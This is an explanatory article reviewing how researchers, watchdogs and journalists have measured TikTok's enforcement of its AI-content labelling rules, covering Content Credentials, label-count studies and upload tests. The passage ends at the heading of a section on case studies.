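# Criticism of TikTok's AI label enforcement by researchers and watchdogs

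## What TikTok requires and how its AI labels are applied

TikTok is a short-video platform with more than a billion users. Since 2023 it has required people who post realistic AI-generated content (video, images or audio made or substantially altered with generative AI) to disclose this to viewers. The company also labels some posts itself. Since 2024, and mostly since the middle of 2025, researchers, watchdog groups and journalists have checked how well this works and repeatedly found AI-generated posts with no label. How far those findings count against TikTok depends on what its rule covers and how posts get labeled.

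TikTok's official AI label is a short line of text below the caption. It is a creator label if the person posting switches it on, and a TikTok-applied label if the company's systems add it. Creator labels read something like "Creator labeled as AI-generated". Creators can also mention AI in the caption, in their own words or hashtags, but this caption disclosure does not add an official label to the post.

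### The rule and its exceptions

The rule is part of TikTok's Community Guidelines, whose latest major revision dates from 24 September 2026. ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, a record on a site that archives platforms' terms, quotes the short version, which requires "clear labeling" wherever AI or editing is used "to realistically depict people or scenes". The previous edition, from the second half of 2025, is more relevant to much of the research. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, reproduces that edition in full.

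That edition gives four examples of content that needs disclosure:

- a video in which one person's face replaces another's;
- a clip in which AI makes someone appear to say something they never said;
- a scene with a background, object or person added or removed in a misleading way;
- AI audio that mimics a real person's voice.

TikTok does not require disclosure for small edits such as cropping and colour correction, artistic styles such as anime, or generic text-to-speech narration that does not use a recognisable individual's voice. *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026), the marketing-software company Hootsuite's guide to the newer guidelines, also lists everyday makeup filters and AI-written captions or scripts as exempt.

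The word "realistic" causes most of the difficulty, and TikTok has defined it in two slightly different ways. The guidelines that took effect in May 2024 applied it to content that "would lead someone to believe that the person shown is real", or that the event really happened (TikTok, 2024). The 2025 edition applies it to "content that looks like it could be real", with AI images that resemble photographs as the example. A photographic-looking clip of a cat flying an airliner is arguably exempt under the 2024 wording, because hardly anyone would believe it happened, but arguably covered by the 2025 wording, because it looks like footage. Two careful reviewers could disagree about such a video, so any count of violations depends partly on the reviewer's judgment.

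Creators can disclose AI use with TikTok's official label or with "a clear caption, watermark, or sticker", so a post can comply with the rule without carrying the official label. The guidelines do not define "clear". A caption that opens with "I made this with AI" surely qualifies, but #ai at the end of a long string of hashtags is more doubtful.

TikTok bans some AI-generated content even when it is labeled, including fake footage of a crisis, material made to look like it comes from a real news source, invented political endorsements, and the likeness of a private person who has not consented. If someone posts a fabricated news bulletin about a bombing without a label, the missing label is a smaller problem than the banned content itself.

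Under the 2025 edition, TikTok may remove an unlabelled post, restrict it, or label it itself, depending on the harm the post could cause. The clause contains no fixed scale of strikes or suspensions. If a researcher reports an unlabelled video, TikTok can therefore add a label and leave the video up without breaking its own rule.

### The creator's switch

TikTok introduced the disclosure requirement in early 2023, a few months before it added a switch for labelling AI content. On 8 August 2023 the social media commentator Matt Navarra posted that the switch had appeared in the app, along with a warning that TikTok might take down undisclosed AI content. Tubefilter (2023), a news site about online video, complained that the company had not made clear what it meant by "realistic scenes". It guessed that a video with a robotic voiceover would need the label, but TikTok's later guidelines exempt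 such videos.

The official launch followed on 19 September. TikTok said in its announcement, *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023), that creators could apply the label to anything AI had completely generated or significantly edited. The requirement is narrower and covers only realistic content. Deciding what people had to disclose was one of TikTok's challenges, according to *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, a case study from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidance on synthetic media.

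A big technical advantage of the switch is that it works for content from any AI tool, since it relies on the creator's knowledge and not on anything in the file. That reliance is also a weakness, because some creators will not know the rule or will decide in good faith that their video does not look real. Others profit when viewers take the video for genuine, and a voluntary switch does nothing to stop them. Engadget's *TikTok will automatically label more AI-generated content in its app* noted in 2024 that TikTok could find the rule difficult to enforce when creators used other companies' AI tools.

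### Content made with TikTok's own tools

When TikTok's own software produced the effect or the video, the company knows that AI was involved and can label the post as it goes up, without the creator's cooperation. In September 2023 it also added "AI" to the names of its AI effects, so that viewers could see from the existing effect labels that AI was used.

This is the most dependable way for a label to reach a post, but it works only while the content stays inside the app. If someone downloads a labelled video, trims it in another program and uploads it again, TikTok receives what looks like a new file. TikTok acknowledged the problem in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) and announced invisible watermarks, signals hidden in the picture that only TikTok can read. Hutchinson reported in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (2026) that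 a public tool for checking files for the watermark followed in November 2026.

### Content Credentials

For content made with other companies' tools, TikTok relies partly on provenance metadata, which is machine-readable information in a file about how the file was made. The main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body in which Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI take part.

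1. An AI image generator produces a picture and writes a small block of data, called a manifest, into the file. The manifest lists facts about the file's history, including that a generative model created it.
2. The generator computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed the picture data, and stores it in the manifest.
3. The generator signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate that travels with the signature identifies the signer.
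4. A platform that receives the file checks the signature, recomputes the hash, and looks in the manifest for an entry about generative AI. (It has to look for that entry in particular, because some cameras attach Content Credentials to ordinary photographs.)

If someone alters the picture or the manifest along the way, the signature or the hash no longer matches, so the platform can detect the change. But the scheme doesn't stop anyone from deleting the manifest, and a file without one looks like the billions of files that never had one. Valid credentials are therefore good evidence of a file's origin, but a platform can infer very little when they are missing.

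On 9 May 2024, TikTok announced in *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) that it was starting to label AI-generated uploads from certain other platforms automatically by reading their Content Credentials. It said it was the first video-sharing platform to do so. TikTok began with images and videos and said audio would follow soon. It also planned to attach Content Credentials to TikTok content so that other platforms could recognise downloaded files. TikTok warned that the increase in automatic labels "may be gradual at first", because it could identify and label this content only if the file carried the metadata.

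This can go wrong in three ways. First, the AI tool may never have written a manifest. MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata* called the generative AI projects outside C2PA a "labeling blind spot". Second, the manifest may have been lost, for instance because the creator made a screen recording or used an editing app that discards metadata. TikTok can reasonably say that it controls neither of these. Third, the manifest may reach TikTok intact, but the platform does not read it, or reads it and adds no label. This failure is TikTok's responsibility, and researchers have tested for it by uploading files whose contents they knew.

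### Detection models and moderators

TikTok also tries to recognise AI-generated content that has no metadata or disclosure. In September 2023 it began testing an automatic "AI-generated" label, which it aimed to eventually apply to all content it detected as made or edited with AI. By November 2025 it listed "our own detection models" among its methods, alongside creator labels and Content Credentials. It had also changed the labels to give more context on whether they came from the creator, a TikTok AI tool or detection.

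A detection model estimates from patterns in the picture or sound how likely it is that AI produced them, and TikTok has to choose how high that estimate must be before a label appears. A strict threshold leaves many AI videos unlabeled, while a loose one leads TikTok to label real footage as AI-generated, which is a serious error if the video shows, for example, police violence. New video generators also leave different traces from old ones, so a model that worked last year may miss this year's output. In its announcements, TikTok does not give an error rate for its models or say where it has set the threshold.

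Under the 2025 guidelines, TikTok's team can also label an unlabelled post. According to the California filing, TikTok uses automated review before content appears on the platform and may send videos with many views to human moderators. TikTok may therefore have had more than one chance to catch a realistic AI video that has millions of views and no label, although the filing does not say that these moderators routinely look for missing AI labels.

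TikTok often cites the total number of videos it has labelled, which had reached 1.3 billion by November 2025. In July 2026, C2PA put the figure at more than 3 billion pieces of content, which may not be the same unit. These totals don't show the labelling rate, the share of AI-generated posts that carry a label. Calculating that rate also requires the number of AI-generated posts TikTok failed to label, which outside researchers have tried to estimate.

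### What EU law adds

Several of TikTok's critics work in Europe and judge the company by EU law as well as its own guidelines. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), including TikTok, to assess the systemic risks their services create and to respond with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Article 35(1) lists measures that this response may, but need not, include. One of these, in point (k), is to prominently mark what EU law calls deepfakes: generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Point (k) also mentions giving users an easy way to flag such material.

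Marking deepfakes is one option on the DSA's list of measures for reducing risk, so a single unmarked deepfake on TikTok does not breach the law. Even a low labelling rate would not prove a breach by itself, because a regulator would have to show that the company's measures as a whole were inadequate to the risk. A low rate would still be relevant evidence, particularly if TikTok had cited its labels as its way of dealing with that risk.

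The EU's AI Act is more direct, but it mostly addresses other parties. Article 50, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. It also requires deployers, the people or organisations using an AI system, to disclose deepfakes. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so the duty covers businesses that post deepfakes but not teenagers who post them for fun. TikTok is a provider when it offers its own generative tools, but it has no duty under Article 50 to label other people's videos that it hosts. The article should still affect TikTok indirectly, because as more AI tools mark their output, the company can blame missing metadata for fewer unlabelled posts.

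### A creator's breach and a failure of detection

TikTok requires creators to label AI-generated content only if it is realistic. In May 2024, it also promised to automatically label AI-generated content that carries Content Credentials, and it did not limit this promise to realistic content. An AI-generated post can therefore lack an official label because the creator broke the rule, because TikTok did not keep its promise, or because neither the rule nor the promise covered the post.

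| AI-generated post with no official label | Did the creator break the rule? | Did TikTok's labelling fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Anime-style clip, no metadata | No | No |
| Anime-style clip, Content Credentials intact at upload | No | Yes, measured against the May 2024 promise |
| Realistic video with a clear caption disclosure, no metadata | No | Its detection models missed the video, but viewers had the information |
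| Realistic video, no disclosure, no metadata | Yes | Its detection models missed the video, though TikTok never promised to catch every one |
| Realistic video, no disclosure, Content Credentials intact at upload | Yes | Yes, measured against the May 2024 promise |

Viewers can usually judge whether a creator followed TikTok's AI disclosure rules by checking whether the post looks realistic and whether its caption mentions AI. It is harder to judge whether TikTok should have labeled the post automatically, because viewers cannot see the original upload and so cannot tell whether it contained metadata for the platform to read.

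## Counts of labels on AI videos found on TikTok

In four main studies since early 2025, researchers have collected AI-generated posts from TikTok and counted how many carried a label. In the three samples from 2025, between a third and a half of the posts had a label or disclosure, and creators had added nearly all of the official labels. By August 2026, in a different kind of sample, TikTok was adding most of the official labels itself.

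### How many AI posts carry a label

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, ran the first of its two counts in June 2025 and reported it in *AI-GENERATED ALGORITHMIC VIRALITY* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers opened new TikTok accounts that appeared to be in Spain, Germany and Poland. On 16 and 26 June, they searched for 13 hashtags: #trump, #zelensky, #pope, #history, #health and their translations. None of these relates to AI, so the results show what people run into without looking for it. Two coders separately judged whether the top 30 results for each search contained AI imagery, using software that hid captions and labels to avoid swaying them. About a quarter of the results did.

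The study counted a post as labelled if it had an official label or a caption disclosure. It reports that 58% of the AI posts had neither in the first collection and 41% in the second, which it summarises as about half. The second figure may be a mistake, because the study's country breakdown for 26 June suggests that about 41% of AI posts were labelled, not unlabelled. That is the average of the labelling rates in Spain (about 62%), Germany (45%) and Poland (23%), weighted by the number of AI posts in each country. Similarly, 17% of posts that mixed AI and real imagery had a label, as did 53% of wholly AI-generated posts, which gives a combined rate of about 42%. The labelling rate was therefore probably a little over 40% on both dates.

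The second count, AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, came out on 3 December 2025. It covers what the group calls agentic AI accounts, which mass-produce AI-generated posts with little human work. To find them, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) opened a new TikTok account in Italy and trained its recommendation feed by watching AI videos to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds. They noted which accounts TikTok recommended next, then monitored 354 accounts from 13 August to 13 September 2025. A program visited each profile daily, and the researchers automatically checked the posts for official labels and AI-related words in the captions.

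AI Forensics describes its study as covering 43,798 posts, only 9,898 of which were published during the monitoring month. Its label count covers 25,150 posts, and it does not explain why the count leaves out the rest. It may have excluded accounts that also posted real footage, since it treated a post as AI-generated if its account posted nothing else.

| Marking on the post | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
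| None | 13,934 | 55.4% |
| Creator label | 7,630 | 30.3% |
| Caption disclosure | 2,946 | 11.7% |
| TikTok-applied label | 347 | 1.4% |
| Internal mark for "not AI" | 293 | 1.2% |

The last row refers to a hidden data field that is normally empty when a post has no label. On 293 posts it held a zero, which the authors take to mean that TikTok's system had classified the post as not AI-generated. Viewers saw no label on these posts either, so 56.6% had no disclosure at all, slightly more than the 55% that AI Forensics reports.

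An official label or a caption disclosed AI use on 10,923 posts (43%), and 7,977 (32%) had an official label. The 43% is the fairer measure of whether creators complied, because TikTok's rule accepts "a clear caption". But TikTok cuts off long captions, so the 32% is closer to the share of posts on which viewers are sure to see a disclosure. Of the accounts that mentioned AI in their captions, 85% did so within the first 80 characters, so most were not trying to hide it.

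In her master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) counted only official labels. She collected 6,276 TikTok videos posted since November 2023 with at least one of 25 AI-related hashtags, such as #aiart or #aivideo. About 37% had an official label (her discussion section gives 38%). Nearly all the videos in her sample would count as disclosed under AI Forensics' method because of their hashtags, so her 37% is comparable to the 32% from December, not the 43%. Her figure understates the rate for AI-generated videos because the sample included tutorials about AI tools, which use the same hashtags but often need no label.

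### Deepfakes about war, politics and disasters

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on subjects such as war, where a missing AI label matters more than it does on a cat video. At the end of August 2026, the researchers collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They used 15 keywords for subjects that the EU's Digital Services Act treats as risky, including "war", "explosion", "trump" and "migrants", and five keywords about AI itself. Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, and used guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2026 to decide which were deepfakes under the EU's definition.

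Of the 400 posts that came from the risk keywords, 43 were deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had an official label. The 33% is best read as the share of deepfakes with an official label from any source. The abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but according to the method section, the audit also counted creator labels, and the researchers could not reliably tell the two apart on X and YouTube.

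The 33% also combines four platforms, so it is not TikTok's own rate. For AI-generated posts and deepfakes from the risk keywords, the reported range across the platforms is 20% to 50%. Each platform contributed about 11 of these deepfakes on average, so a single video changes the rate by about nine percentage points. This is good evidence that deepfakes on sensitive subjects often go unlabeled, but weak evidence about how TikTok compares with its competitors. Among deepfakes in the 500-post sample with a public view count, the median was 160,000 views.

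### Who adds the labels

In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found one label applied by TikTok. Creators had added about 96% of the official labels in both of that year's larger samples, Kuipers' data and the December report's. If caption disclosures are also counted, TikTok added about 3% of all disclosures in the December sample (347 of 10,923).

The 3% figure is a little unfair to TikTok, which has less reason to add a label when a creator has already disclosed the use of AI. A better measure is how often TikTok labelled posts whose creators had disclosed nothing. The December table has at most 14,574 such posts, and TikTok labelled 347 of them, or about 2.4%. If some of the 347 also had a caption disclosure, the true figure is lower.

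Stanusch and colleagues also estimate in the December report that TikTok's AI detection "has an accuracy of 95%". They do not show how they got this figure, and their own numbers don't seem to produce it. If the 293 "not AI" marks are the only errors among 25,150 posts, the accuracy is almost 99%. If only the posts that TikTok's system classified are counted, with 347 right and 293 wrong, it is 54%. Neither calculation counts the 13,934 posts with no marking as misses, although they are the main problem. The 95% figure should not count as evidence in TikTok's favour.

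With so little labelling by TikTok, almost everything depended on the creators. The December report sorts 379 accounts by how consistently they disclosed AI use:

- 38 accounts (10%) always did;
- 112 accounts (30%) never did;
- 229 accounts (60%) did so on some posts but not on others.

The accounts that labelled only some of their AI posts are the most revealing, because their owners evidently knew how to add a label. Some of their unlabelled posts may have been too unrealistic to need one. But about two-thirds of the monitored accounts stuck to a single type of content, often with only slight variations, so it's hard to see why only some of an account's videos would need a label. In a few cases, the researchers also saw an AI hashtag disappear from a caption for a day and then return.

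A year later, by contrast, creators had added only 37% of the official labels on the 2,805 TikTok posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, so TikTok had added most of them.

| TikTok sample | Posts | Share with an official label | Creators' share of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuipers, early 2025, AI hashtags | 6,276 | 37% | 96% |
| Stanusch and colleagues, August–September 2025, agentic AI accounts | 25,150 | 32% | 96% |
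| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026, all keywords | 2,805 | 21% | 37% |
| Same study, AI keywords only | 722 | 50% | Not given |
| Same study, risk keywords only | 2,083 | 11% | Not given |

In the third column, the 2025 figure of 32% is a share of AI posts, while the 21% is a share of all posts that came up in the searches, including ordinary news footage. The fall therefore does not mean that labelling got worse.

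The last column is harder to interpret. The 2025 accounts were mass producers of AI content, while the 2026 posts came from all kinds of accounts. If mass producers tend to use tools that write no provenance metadata, or remove it before posting, TikTok would label few of their posts in any year. The 2026 posts were also newer, with about 71% of those on TikTok dating from that year, when more AI tools may have been marking their output, partly because of the EU's AI Act. The creators' share could also fall because fewer creators used the switch.

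The most comparable figures are for posts with AI hashtags or keywords, where the share with an official label rose from 37% to 50%. This is suggestive at best, because the keywords differ and neither sample excludes posts that merely discuss AI. Still, sampling differences probably don't explain all of such a large shift toward TikTok-applied labels. In the same authors' upload test, TikTok also labelled a larger share of files than in an earlier test. Repeating the 2025 count on the same accounts would provide much stronger evidence.

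### Labels and views

AI Forensics found no sign that AI labels reduce a video's views on TikTok. Such a reduction would give creators a motive to leave the labels off. In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts, and the December report found no relevant correlation between a label and a video's reach.

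Kuipers found that labelled TikToks had higher median views than unlabelled ones. She used only creator labels for this comparison, because they are in place from the moment a video goes up. The effect was small (r = 0.11, where 0.1 is the conventional minimum for a small effect). A randomly chosen labelled video would have more views than a randomly chosen unlabelled one about 57% of the time. Labelled videos also drew more comments and fewer likes per view, but these differences were negligible.

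The two results are compatible because the comparison groups differ. AI Forensics compared AI posts with other AI posts, whereas a sample that Kuipers checked by hand suggests that more than two-fifths of her unlabelled videos were not AI-generated. Her result may therefore reflect the popularity of AI videos relative to tutorials and other posts with AI hashtags, more than any effect of the label. None of the studies was an experiment, so a label could still reduce the views of a particular video. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite social media research in which engagement declined for content with an AI label. In these samples, TikTok creators who were open about using AI faced no obvious penalty.

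### From a missing label to missing enforcement

AI Forensics concludes in the December report that two-thirds of the creators label inconsistently "while TikTok does nothing to enforce this". The counts support the claim about inconsistent labeling better than the claim that TikTok does nothing to enforce it.

TikTok requires a label only on realistic content, so the number of missing labels depends on how broadly that requirement is read. Kuipers manually checked 154 unlabelled TikToks and judged that 74 (48%) should have had a label. But 85% of those 74 were "clearly unrealistic" videos, which she read TikTok's guidelines as covering. On the narrower reading, only about 11 of the 154 videos (7%) broke the rule. These included celebrities made to dance and footage of real talent shows with impossible transformations added. The right number is probably between 7% and 48%, because TikTok's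 rule, as Rijsbosch and colleagues quote it, covers "realistic-looking scenes or people", which arguably includes some impossible scenes that look like camera footage.

Kuipers also reports that 67% of the videos that needed a label had one. This figure is too high, even on her reading of the rule, because she checked equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled videos, although unlabelled ones were far more common in her full dataset. Correcting for that lowers the figure to about 54%.

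AI Forensics' samples have the same weakness, but it probably does not overturn the result. In June 2025, more than 80% of the AI posts were photorealistic. If a fifth of the posts in the December sample needed no label, and all of those posts were unlabelled, 46% of the remaining posts would still have had no disclosure. This is a rough check, because the December report does not give the share of photorealistic posts, and many photorealistic videos show things nobody would believe, such as politicians as toddlers.

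Creators can also comply by putting a clear watermark or sticker on the video. The December count did not check for these, but the omission seems to matter little. Among 141 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues judged to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered across the four platforms, 31 had a visible AI marking in the picture, but 25 of those also had an official label or a mention of AI in the caption. In 14 of the 31, the only marking in the picture was a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which many viewers would not recognise.

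The researchers may also have misidentified some AI-generated posts. Two coders independently checked most of the 500-post sample and, before discussing their differences, agreed 84% of the time on whether a post was a deepfake. They called a post AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it. Five posts that they had marked as unclear or as showing no such signs had an official AI label. The platforms may have mislabelled real footage, or the coders may have missed convincing fakes. If coders generally miss the most convincing fakes, the measured labelling rate could be too high or too low, depending on how often those videos have labels. The December report used a cruder method, classifying whole accounts rather than individual posts.

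The samples are also far from representative of TikTok. AI Forensics found many agentic AI accounts quickly by training a feed to show AI content, but the feed then kept serving more of whatever the researchers had just watched. AI Forensics acknowledges that this pushed the sample toward sexualised videos of women, and that the Italian account brought in more Italian content. The 43% disclosure rate for those accounts may therefore not hold for AI content on TikTok as a whole. *Measuring and Evaluating AI-Generated Content on TikTok*, a student project by Ye, Mehta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, uses a random sample of TikTok videos to avoid this bias. It compares creators' tags, TikTok's labels and the results of an independent detection model. The abstract describes this method but gives no labelling rate.

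A count of public posts also leaves out anything TikTok has already removed, and removal is one way it can enforce the rule. By 13 November 2025, 68 of the 383 accounts that Stanusch and colleagues had originally identified were no longer accessible. The researchers could not tell how many TikTok had taken down and how many the owners had deleted or renamed. Three of the TikTok deepfakes in the 2026 sample had also disappeared two to four weeks after collection, and only one of them had a label. TikTok can restrict a post's reach without outsiders noticing, too. The counts therefore do not establish that TikTok does nothing, but the unlabelled posts that researchers found were still up at the time, some of them after months.

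Researchers cannot tell from a count why TikTok failed to label a particular post, because they, like other viewers, cannot see the original upload.

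## Tests that upload known AI files

In an upload test, researchers make the AI file themselves, so they know what TikTok received. They can check the file's metadata before posting. They also leave the creator label off, so any official label must come from TikTok. If the file had valid Content Credentials and no label appears, TikTok cannot blame the AI tool or the creator's editing app. In May 2024, TikTok said it could use this metadata to "instantly recognize and label" AI-generated content.

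Journalists and academics ran four such tests between October 2025 and September 2026. In the first two, TikTok labelled no files from other companies' tools. It labelled about a third of them in the next test and 10 of 17 files in the last, which included two from its sister app CapCut.

### The first tests, in October 2025

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test using one clip made with Sora, OpenAI's video app. Reporters confirmed that the clip's Content Credentials named OpenAI as the issuer and included the words "Created using Generative AI", then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice. It read "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and was in the video's description, which viewers must click to see. All eight platforms stripped the credentials, so viewers could not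 check the clip's origin. TikTok did not respond to a request for comment.

One clip is not much evidence about eight companies, but the missing label counts more against TikTok than against most of the others because TikTok had made a specific promise about AI video. LinkedIn had made the same promise, Meta and Pinterest had made it only for images, and Snapchat did not appear to have any ties to the standard.

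Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, reported the results of a much larger test on 23 October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest performed best, at 55%. TikTok labelled content made with its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, although it had made its labelling promise 17 months earlier.

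TikTok, Meta and Pinterest declined to comment on the record and gave Indicator only background information. They did not dispute the findings, and said AI labelling was a work in progress that would improve. A month later, TikTok said labels can be lost when videos are edited or re-uploaded, but that does not explain the Post's result, because the reporters had confirmed that the credentials were there.

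A missing label does not prove that TikTok failed to read the metadata. Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's content authenticity work and is a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. If TikTok does this, the failure would be easier to fix, but viewers would still see no label.

### Why platforms miss files that carry metadata

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram had the lowest rate, labelling 15 of 105 images.

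This was clear progress for TikTok, since every file came from another company's tool. Google deserves some of the credit because it had begun attaching Content Credentials more consistently.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains metadata standards for the media industry, used the March results to work out why platforms recognised some files and not others. AI tools can all label their output with the same standard term, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", but they can write it in different places. One is the ordinary metadata that photo software has long used, and another is a C2PA manifest, the signed block of data behind Content Credentials. IPTC recommends ordinary metadata and allows a manifest as an alternative. Meta AI used ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google used manifests that followed different versions of the C2PA specification.

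A platform that looks in only one place, or understands only one version, will miss the rest:

- LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but did not recognise Meta's files.
- Pinterest recognised files from Meta and OpenAI but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests.
- Instagram seemed to read the ordinary field and ignore C2PA.
- TikTok did not recognise the Meta AI images, from which IPTC concluded that it was not checking the ordinary field.

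These patterns make TikTok's result look a little better. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the files while missing one company's, so each of the three companies probably supplied about a third of the total. A platform that read only Content Credentials could therefore have labelled at most about two-thirds of the files. If TikTok received a similar mix, it labelled around half of those that carried Content Credentials, which is the fairest comparison with its promise. LinkedIn's results show that a platform could read the half that TikTok missed.

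IPTC recommends that AI tools write the disclosure in both places. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will to make it a priority. His criticism seems fair for credentials that a competitor already reads, but less fair for Meta's images, because Meta was not attaching Content Credentials to them even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

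Metadata formats don't explain everything, because Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared.

### Seventeen files in September 2026

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested a wider range of tools. They asked ten AI generators for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool offered both, so they got 17 files. They checked the files for markings and posted them publicly from an empty account. After 24 hours, they recorded which posts had a label and deleted the posts.

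| AI tool | Machine-readable marking in the file | Video on TikTok | Image on TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Content Credentials and an invisible watermark | Labelled | Labelled |
| Grok | Content Credentials | Labelled | Labelled |
| CapCut | Content Credentials | Labelled | Labelled |
| Adobe | Content Credentials | Labelled | Missed |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials; invisible watermark in the image | Missed | Missed |
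| Runway | Content Credentials and an invisible watermark | No file | Missed |
| Meta AI | Ordinary metadata field | No file | Labelled |
| Kling AI | A metadata tag reading "AIGC" | Labelled | Missed |
| HappyHorse | A metadata tag reading "AIGC" | Labelled | No file |
| Luma | None | Missed | Missed |

TikTok labelled 10 of the 17 files, or 59%. The two Luma files carried only a visible watermark, so TikTok had no metadata to read. Excluding those two, it labelled 10 of 15, or 67%.

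The May 2024 promise applies to the 11 files with Content Credentials, of which TikTok labelled seven. Two of those seven came from CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. TikTok labelled five of the nine files from unrelated companies, missing both OpenAI files, the Adobe image and the Runway image.

The results for the two OpenAI files are the most damaging to TikTok. The researchers confirmed that both files had readable Content Credentials, and Instagram and X labelled both. TikTok failed to label the video, which came from Sora 2, 11 months after it had failed to label a Sora video with intact credentials in the Post's test.

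IPTC's analysis suggests that TikTok may be able to read the version of the standard that Google used but not OpenAI's, which would explain why it labelled both Gemini files and neither OpenAI file. Nobody has tested this directly, and either company may have changed its format since March. The explanation also doesn't fit the Adobe files well, because they had the same type of metadata but different results. TikTok may instead handle images less well than videos.

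| Platform | All files labelled | Videos | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 9 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | Not tested |
| X | 7 of 17 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

TikTok did as well as Instagram and slightly better than YouTube on videos, which make up most of what its users watch. Instagram's overall lead comes entirely from images. Six of Instagram's 14 labels also appear to have been only in the post's description, while TikTok shows all of its labels directly. Someone scrolling past would probably have seen more labels on TikTok, although Instagram detected more of the files.

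TikTok also labelled three of the four files whose metadata was not in the Content Credentials format. One was the Meta AI image, a type of file TikTok had not recognised in March. Either TikTok had started reading more kinds of metadata, or its detection models had recognised the pictures themselves. The researchers could not tell which, because they saw only whether a label appeared.

The Luma files were harder to detect, and TikTok labelled neither. Instagram labelled the Luma image and YouTube labelled the Luma video, so platforms can sometimes detect such files without metadata. These two misses are still less serious than the OpenAI ones, because TikTok's promise covered the OpenAI files.

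### Labels in downloaded files

TikTok did better than the other platforms at labeling downloaded files. Before deleting their posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded copies wherever the platforms allowed it and checked them for markings. Only TikTok consistently embedded its own AI label in the file, both in the ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials. YouTube did so in some files.

Embedding the label fulfilled TikTok's 2024 promise that other platforms could recognise downloaded files. It also matches the European Commission's election guidelines under the Digital Services Act, which recommend that labels stay with content when people reshare it.

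The benefit depends on TikTok labelling the video. The researchers found that TikTok and other platforms stripped most of the original markings, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools can detect. The Sora 2 video had no invisible watermark that Google's tool could find, and OpenAI's tool checks only images. A copy downloaded from TikTok may therefore have carried less evidence of its origin than the file the researchers uploaded.

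TikTok might have added an invisible watermark to the Sora 2 video, since the watermarks it announced in November 2025 were also meant for uploads with Content Credentials. If it did, TikTok had recognised the credentials and still showed viewers no label.

### How far the results can be generalised

The September test used only 17 files, so one more label would have raised TikTok's rate by about six percentage points. The researchers also used a single account and posted everything within a short period. Indicator had found that the upload device made a difference, so the same files might have produced a different score if uploaded from another phone.

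TikTok labelled no third-party files in October 2025 and more than half in September 2026, which is encouraging, but the tests used different files. Indicator's second audit covered three companies' tools, while the September test covered ten. Among the Google, Meta and OpenAI files alone, TikTok labelled three of five in September, compared with about a third in March. This suggests improvement, but five files are too few to show how much. A better test would post the same set of files every few months from several accounts and devices.

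The September score also gives each tool roughly equal weight, whatever its popularity. If OpenAI's tools produce far more of the AI content on TikTok than HappyHorse does, TikTok's failure on OpenAI files matters more than its success with HappyHorse. No platform publishes the figures researchers would need to weight the results properly.

Most of the September files were also an easy case, because they came straight from the generator with their metadata intact. Many ordinary posts reach TikTok without metadata, so TikTok's success rate is probably higher in the upload tests than on undisclosed AI posts in general. In AI Forensics' 2025 count, the rate for undisclosed posts was very low.

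The tests may underestimate how often TikTok labels AI videos. Human moderators may check popular videos, but they are unlikely to see a post from an empty account that disappears after a day. TikTok may also label some posts more than 24 hours after upload. Neither possibility excuses a missing label on a file with Content Credentials, but a popular video without metadata might be more likely to get a label than the Luma files were.

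The Post and Rijsbosch et al. tested only AI-generated files, so their results don't measure how often TikTok wrongly labels real footage. A platform that labelled every upload would have scored 100%. This omission matters little for Content Credentials, which explicitly record that AI made the file, but a great deal for detection models.

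## Individual cases, and what TikTok changed

Unlike upload tests, individual cases involve posts that real users and advertisers shared with an audience, and they can reveal how TikTok responds when someone points out a missing label. They aren't evidence of how common missing labels are, because journalists and watchdogs look for bad examples and rarely report on posts that TikTok labelled correctly.

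### Altered videos of President Biden

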